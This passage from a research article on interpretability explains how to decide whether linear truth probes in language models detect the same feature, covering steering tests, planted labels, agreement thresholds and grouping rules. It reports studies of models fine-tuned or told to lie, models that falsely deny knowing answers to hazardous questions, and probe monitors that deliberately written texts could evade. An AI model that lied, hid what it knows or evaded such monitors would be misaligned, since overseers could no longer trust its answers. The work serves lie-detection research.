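| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
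| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, nearly every direction in a five-dimensional cone changed the answer. The rates fell sharply in the smaller models, where Yu and colleagues suggest the extra dimensions may capture unrelated features. Responses to unrelated instructions changed little, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the changed answers.

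These directions may still not represent truth. A direction that controls whether the model says "Yes", like C in the invented table, would satisfy all three aims. Asking the model whether each statement is false would test for this. Yu and colleagues also report no results for random directions. Most of the vectors they found had cosines of around a billionth with the difference of means, far smaller than is typical even of unrelated directions, so this orthogonality probably comes from the method rather than the model.

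Even a genuine cone of truth directions doesn't show that a model has several truth features. Suppose true statements have the activation (3, 3), false ones have (1, 1), and the model answers "Yes" if the two entries add up to more than 4. Ablating either entry of a true statement's activation leaves a total of 3, so the answer becomes "No". Ablating any direction between the two leaves even less. Adding a vector of length 3 along any of these directions to a false statement's activation gives a total of at least 5, so the answer becomes "Yes". This model has a two-dimensional cone of truth directions, but its answer depends only on the sum of the two entries.

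Distributed alignment search measures the number of causal dimensions more directly. It looks for k dimensions where swapping their values between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. In the sum example, one dimension along (1, 1) is enough. Cho and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 32 on five models and got the best results with one to five dimensions. A best result at five doesn't prove that four would fail, so these numbers are closer to upper limits than to counts of features.

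Orthogonal directions can still influence each other in later layers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on one doesn't affect the other.

### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues compared the effects of truth directions that work in every domain with those of directions that work in only one. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how much steering Llama-3.1-8B with each direction changed the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

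The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer. Most of the effective directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

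Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The more plausible one is that the test covers only factual knowledge, while the general direction also reflects sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. The other explanation is that a general direction is only a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. But the specific directions in this experiment can't be the ones combined, because the method makes them orthogonal to the general direction.

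The experiment suggests that a direction's accuracy as a probe doesn't predict how useful it is for steering, but the effects are small. Ying and colleagues describe them as modest changes in confidence that don't reliably flip answers. They report results for only one steering strength and sign. If the response to small changes is roughly linear, steering the other way along the general direction would raise the difference. They report no results for random directions, so it is unclear how unusual a change of 0.05 is.

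### Equal predictions with unequal effects

If two probes have identical scores on every input, their weights w and v can differ only along directions in which activations don't vary, so Σw = Σv. Multiplying a probe's weights by Σ gives the change in activation that normally accompanies a higher score (see the section on comparing directions), so this change is the same for both probes. In the three-coordinate example, it is (1, 1, 0.9) for probes 1 and 2, and adding twice this vector to (−1, −1, −1) changes the output to "true".

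In this example, the model stores one feature in two places and reads only one of them. The probes' effects differ only when someone moves the activation along a probe's weights. Moving it along probe 1's weights can produce (1, −1, −1), an activation that no text produces here.

If two probes make the same predictions but intervening along their directions has different effects, they should therefore count as one feature for choosing which answers to trust or monitoring an unaltered model. Anyone who wants to steer or edit the model along a single direction should treat them as two features, since only one of the directions will work.

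The two directions also count as separate features for anyone monitoring a model that someone else is steering. If steering changes coordinate 2 from −1 to +1, probe 2 outputs "true" while probe 1 still outputs "false". The probes now label some inputs differently because the inputs that matter include altered activations. Further training could also make the probes disagree if it changed one copy of the feature but not the other.

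## Reaching a verdict and counting the distinct candidates

The tests differ greatly in cost, and an early result can make a later test unnecessary. This procedure starts with the cheapest.

1. Write down the purpose, and choose the criterion, target inputs and tolerance to suit it.
2. Orient every probe on ordinary true and false statements, and keep that orientation from then on.
3. Refit each probe on several samples of its own training data. Average the refits for the comparison, and keep the separate ones for setting thresholds.
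4. Correlate the probes' scores on new inputs, both overall and within the true and false classes.
5. Count disagreements on a random sample of target inputs, and count them again on separating inputs.
6. If the probes agree, search for an equally good probe that disagrees.
7. If the purpose is to remove information or to add a second monitor, erase each probe's labels and try to recover the other's.
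8. If the purpose is causal, steer and ablate along both directions.

A systematic disagreement in step 5 settles the labeling question, so the search in step 6 is needed only if the probes agree.

Step 2 can hide a real difference if it uses the wrong inputs. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment in which truth and a character's answers differed only on texts about companies. They chose each probe's sign using the other texts, so they could still see that a probe matching the character's answers was wrong about companies.

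Two probes can also give opposite answers on one kind of input without being the same direction with its sign reversed. The mixed-fitted and ally-fitted Gemma probes ranked rival trials in nearly opposite orders, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a final-layer cosine of +0.53 between them. If one were the other with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Low plain cosine, but the same labeling on random and separating inputs | One feature, redundantly encoded |
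| High plain cosine, but systematic disagreement | Distinct features |
| Disagreement that fades as more refits are averaged | One feature, fitted with noise |
| Disagreement that survives averaging and recurs on new statements about the same topic | Distinct features for any purpose that includes the topic |
| Same labeling, but no separating inputs in the test set | No verdict yet |
| Disagreement only on odd inputs, such as garbled text | One feature if such inputs can't occur in use, otherwise two |
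| After erasing A's labels, B's are no easier to recover than those of a refit of A | Same information |
| Same labeling, but different effects when steering | One feature for reading the model, two for steering it |
| Neither direction has more effect than random ones | No causal verdict |

When two probes disagree on odd inputs, the verdict depends on how many such inputs they will be run on and who chooses the inputs. A disagreement on one input in 10,000 hardly matters to someone with 500 questions. But a monitor that processes a million texts a day would get about 100 such inputs daily, and more if someone were writing texts to evade it.

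Reaching a causal verdict requires testing several steering strengths. At layer 24 of a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, strong steering along either of two directions completely controlled the answers, so the directions looked identical. At about half that strength, reversing the steering changed the rate of truthful answers on one class of trials by 98 percentage points for one direction and 43 for the other. At layer 40, the directions had a cosine of 0.54, the lowest of the five layers tested, but neither had much effect on the answers, so the steering results there don't support a causal verdict.

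### Setting thresholds from pairs with known answers

To interpret a 96% agreement rate between two probes, we can make the same measurements on pairs of probes known to have found the same feature and on pairs known to have found different ones. Two copies of a probe may never agree more than 96% of the time, or they may agree far more often than that.

Refitting a probe ten times, each time on a new sample drawn from its training data with repeats allowed, gives ten copies and 45 pairs to compare. If 95% of the pairs disagree on no more than 4% of the target inputs, 4% is a reasonable tolerance. Fitting each copy to only half the data would make the copies noisier than the original probes and the tolerance too generous.

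The copies should resemble the probes under comparison, because some labels give much more stable directions than others. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.71 between probes for the same target from different random seeds, in networks that solve mazes and puzzles. At one stage of the maze task, only four targets had stable directions, with cosines from 0.47 to 0.79. Several other probes were 78% to 85% accurate but had unstable directions. A fixed cosine threshold of 0.7 would wrongly count many of these copies as different features.

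Repeated runs of CCS are a less reliable source of copies. Roger found similar directions from ten random starting points on datasets where CCS was accurate. But when Farquhar and colleagues ended each movie-review prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many CCS runs predicted the word perfectly, while others that differed only in their starting weights did not. Probes refitted under different prompts are also unreliable as copies, because they can agree on ally trials and disagree on rival ones.

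We also need to know how a meaningless direction would score. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples they used for their own, and took the middle 95% of the scores as the range expected by chance. To compare two detectors, they resampled the examples, using the same samples for both, and calculated a 95% interval for the difference.

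If this interval includes zero, the detectors may still differ by more than the tolerance. To call two probes the same, we need the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares eight matched pairs of models, where one model in each pair was trained to deceive and the other was told to. A cosine measured in each model differed by 0.021 on average between the two, with a 90% interval from −0.009 to 0.051. The interval includes zero but extends just past the chosen margin of 0.05, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

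### Planted labels

To create a pair of probes known to be different, researchers plant a second label in the data, make sure it conflicts with truth on known inputs, and fit one probe to truth and another to the planted label. A sound procedure should classify these two probes as distinct.

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues planted labels using random words, Alice's stated opinions and a rule about Alice's behavior. For the rule, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was always right unless the topic was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question, so a probe could predict it only if the model had worked out what she would say. Half the test texts were about companies, and on those Alice's answer conflicted with the correct topic. The CCS probes that failed on companies, mentioned in the section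 on predictions, predicted Alice's answers on those texts, while PCA usually gave the correct topic.

We may still not know exactly which feature a planted probe detects. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that seems to track Alice's stated opinion may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the proposed answer. The calibration still works in either case, because both features are different from truth.

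Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, planted the second label by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". For example, in addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one. When asked whether a city is the capital of a region, he says yes if it is the region's largest city.

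"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using only questions where Alice and Bob give different answers. An AUROC of 1 means the probe matches the truth, and 0 means it matches Bob's answers. Probes in middle layers mostly matched the truth, but some in later layers matched the model's output. Probes trained on Bob's labels mostly still predicted those labels on Alice's prompts, so the activations contained both labels whichever name was in the prompt.

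Some datasets are more useful for calibration than others, because a probe can't find a truth label in a model that can't do the task. On hard questions in Alice's prompts, the models' own answers had an average AUROC of 0.97 for whether one sentence implies another, but only 0.59 for modular addition. If the procedure failed to distinguish an Alice probe from a Bob probe on modular addition, that would not be evidence against the procedure.

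These experiments used models that are now old, and newer test beds cover more realistic conflicts. Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of mathematics problems, then altered one of the two at random by adding a character's approval, adding punctuation or changing the tense. Approval lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 and tense by less than 2. All three are valid planted labels, but approval is the best test of whether an unsupervised search will return the wrong feature.

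*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses role-play with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Oceania from *1984*. On the responses that Gemma 4 31B wrote itself, the study's probe scored 0.964 on average, but only 0.836 for the citizen of Oceania. Testing candidate probes on each character separately would show whether they fail on the same ones.

Al Zami and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. In one part of it, a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions even though it has been shown to know them. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, so a probe for the wording of denials would look like a good lie detector. The researchers therefore selected replies consisting only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78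 of these were lies and 112 were honest.

On these replies, the three main directions from dishonest role-play did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. A direction built to detect whether the model knows the answer separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. The two kinds of direction are therefore distinct in at least some models. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the test controls for the wording of the reply but not for the question.

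Liars' Bench also includes models fine-tuned to lie. As a control, Al Zami and colleagues ran the original model on the same transcripts. If a direction separates lies equally well in the original model's activations, it tracks the text rather than the liar's internal state. They also cite evidence that many fine-tuned liars don't hold the belief they deny, in which case the activations may not contain the label that researchers intended.

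Some pairs occur without being planted, such as the early-layer truth probes that reverse on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that keeps its meaning.

Planted conflicts are usually large, so a procedure that detects them may still miss a small one. Mixing the conflicting inputs with ordinary ones makes the test harder. If a procedure separates two planted probes when their labels differ on 5% of inputs but not when they differ on 1%, a verdict of "same" doesn't rule out differences on about 1% of inputs.

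### Close enough is not transitive

Suppose probes A and B disagree on 4% of inputs, B and C disagree on a different 4%, and the tolerance is 5%. A matches B and B matches C, but A and C disagree on 8%, so they don't match. Pairwise verdicts therefore don't determine the groups, so we also need a grouping rule.

One rule, single linkage, puts two probes in the same group if a chain of matches connects them. It always gives a unique grouping, but with a tolerance of 4%, the first and last probes in a chain of 20 could disagree on up to 76% of inputs.

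Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to match. Any member can then replace any other with a known loss, which is what someone choosing a labeling wants. But the groups may not be unique. In the example above, B can join either A or C. The number of groups is still well defined if we take the smallest number that covers all the probes.

A compromise is to choose a representative for each group and include every probe that matches it. Two probes in the same group can then disagree on up to twice the tolerance.

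Exact equality avoids the problem because it is transitive. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, grouped near-optimal decision trees that agreed with each other on the label of every input, and kept one tree from each group. Raising the loss tolerance added many trees but changed the number of distinct labelings relatively little. They warn against grouping by error rate, because trees with the same error rate can be wrong on different inputs.

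Exact equality suits small decision trees, which can produce only a limited number of labelings. Two noisy linear probes will usually differ on at least one of 1,000 statements even if they read the same feature, so exact equality would count almost every probe as a distinct feature. Complete linkage with a tolerance set from refits works better for linear probes.

### An invented example with six probes

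All the numbers in this example are invented. Six probes, A to F, are between 95% and 98.5% accurate on 1,000 random statements, 30 of which are popular errors, half of them medical. A, B and C track truth, D and E track popular opinion, and F tracks truth except on medical statements, where it tracks popular opinion. Each probe also makes some random errors of its own.

The researcher sees only how often the probes agree. The upper right of the table shows their agreement on the random statements, and the lower left shows it on 200 popular errors collected later, half of them medical.

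| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 96.7% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| B | 95.0% | – | 96.6% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| C | 95.5% | 94.5% | – | 93.7% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| D | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | – | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| E | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% | – | 96.1% |
| F | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | – |

The researcher refits each probe ten times. On the random statements, 95% of the pairs of refits disagree on at most 4%, so the tolerance is 4%. The same calculation gives a tolerance of 7% on the popular errors.

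At 4% on the random statements, F matches all five other probes, but A, B and C don't match D or E. Single linkage therefore puts all six in one group. Complete linkage gives two groups, and F can go in either.

| Inputs | Tolerance | Single linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random statements | 2% | 6 groups | 6 groups |
| Random statements | 3.6% | 2 | 3 |
| Random statements | 4% | 1 | 2 |
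| Random statements | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| Popular errors | 4% | 6 | 6 |
| Popular errors | 7% | 3 | 3 |
| Popular errors | 40% | 3 | 3 |

On the random statements, the count falls from six to one as the tolerance rises from 2% to 7%, and no tolerance is clearly right. On the popular errors, both rules give three groups, {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}, at every tolerance from 5.5% to 49%. The choice of tolerance and grouping rule matters much less on separating inputs like these.

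Averaging many refits would also help because it would remove most of the random errors. Truth and popular opinion would still disagree on 3% of the random statements, and F would disagree with each of them on 1.5%. A tolerance of 1% would then give three groups without any new statements.

The right count depends on the intended use. Someone who will never ask about medicine can leave out the medical statements, which puts F in the same group as A, B and C and reduces the number of groups from three to two.

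### How many bits it takes to choose

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger estimated that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, because he counted sums of his 20 probes as candidates too. Each probe can be included in a sum or left out, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

Specifying one of these combinations takes 20 bits. Someone who only wants the answers needs to specify a labeling, which takes log₂ K bits if there are K equally plausible ones. If all 20 probes give the same labeling, so does every sum of them, so K is 1 and no further information is needed, even with a million directions.

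Suppose instead that some of the 20 probes track truth and the rest track popular opinion, and that every score is +1 or −1. Apart from ties, the sign of a sum matches whichever kind of probe it includes more of. The million sums therefore give only two labelings, and one bit is enough to choose between them.

Combining two probes can produce more labelings when their scores vary in size. Suppose the probes have scores s₁ and s₂, and the combination is s₁ + λs₂ with λ positive. The combination agrees with both probes wherever they agree. On each input where they disagree, its answer changes once as λ increases, when λ passes |s₁|/|s₂|. With 30 disputed inputs, these combinations therefore produce at most 31 labelings, and specifying one takes just under 5 bits. Many of the 31 will differ on only one or two inputs, so counting labelings within a small tolerance as the same reduces the number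 further.

In the six-probe example, combining the groups produces no new labeling if all scores have equal size and we ignore the random errors. A new labeling would have to follow truth on medical errors and popular opinion on the others. The truth probes and the popular-opinion probes would then each need more weight than the other two groups together, which is impossible. So there are three labelings, or 1.6 bits.

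The estimate of 20 bits could also be too low. Combinations of 20 directions with unrestricted positive and negative weights can label 1,000 inputs in about 2¹³³ ways, according to a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Almost all of these labelings would be too inaccurate to matter, but the number of accurate ones has to be measured, and Roger does not report it.

Mallen and Belrose give a much lower figure for a related question. They measured the AUROC of random probes on Bob's prompts and concluded that specifying a direction that reaches 75% takes only a few bits. For example, if one random direction in 16 is good enough, four bits will identify one. Specifying any good direction takes fewer bits than specifying a particular one. The models averaged only about 80% on Alice's prompts, so 75% was close to the best available, but it is too low for deciding which answers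 to trust.

### Where to spend trusted labels

A trusted answer helps only if the groups disagree on the question. In the six-probe example, a popular error about medicine separates A, B and C from the other three probes, and a popular error about something else separates D and E from the rest. Two questions are enough to identify the best group if the answers are reliable.

Because the probes and the trusted labels can be wrong, it is safer to ask several questions of each kind and use the majority answer for each kind. If each question independently points to the right group 92% of the time, the majority of five will do so 99.5% of the time. If the answers fit none of the groups, the search has missed the right labeling.

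To choose questions automatically, a researcher can treat the candidates as a committee and ask for labels where its votes are most evenly split. Each group should get one vote, because otherwise a feature with many copies dominates the vote. Suppose there are 18 copies of a truth probe and one probe each for two other features. If only one of the other probes disagrees on an input, the vote is 19 to 1, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. With one vote per group, it is 2 to 1, with an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the question ranks much higher.

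Nguyen and colleagues tested both ways of voting with decision trees on five small datasets. Both methods usually beat a random forest, by up to 20% on one dataset. Counting every duplicate sometimes worked slightly better than counting each labeling once, perhaps because it gave more weight to complex trees. The case for one vote per group is therefore stronger in theory than in these results. As labels accumulated, the number of distinct labelings fell toward a few, while the number of duplicate trees usually kept growing.

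A vote among the probes can't replace trusted labels, because the size of a group depends on the search that produced it. If a search finds popular opinion 18 times and truth twice, popular opinion will win the vote. Canavan and colleagues tried a related method, adding up many unsupervised probes after reversing those that disagreed with the running total on most examples. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

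### What a reported count should include

A count means little without the choices behind it. For the invented example, a usable report would be:

We compared how six linear probes from one search label the same statements. All six read the last token at layer 20. On 200 common misconceptions, half of them medical, the probes form three groups under complete linkage at a tolerance of 7%, which we set from ten refits of each probe. Any tolerance from 5.5% to 49% gives the same count. On 1,000 random statements, the count falls from six to one as the tolerance rises from 2% to 7%, and is two at 4%.

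The report should also describe the search, including how many probes it produced, how many the researchers discarded for low accuracy, whether they looked for equally good probes that disagree, and whether they included linear combinations. For a causal count, it should give the behaviors and steering strengths in place of the test statements, and for an erasure count, the label they erased and the kind of probe they used to look for what remained.

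Releasing every probe's answers and the agreement matrix would let readers with a different purpose regroup the probes. A reader who doesn't care about medicine could then get a count of two without repeating the experiment.
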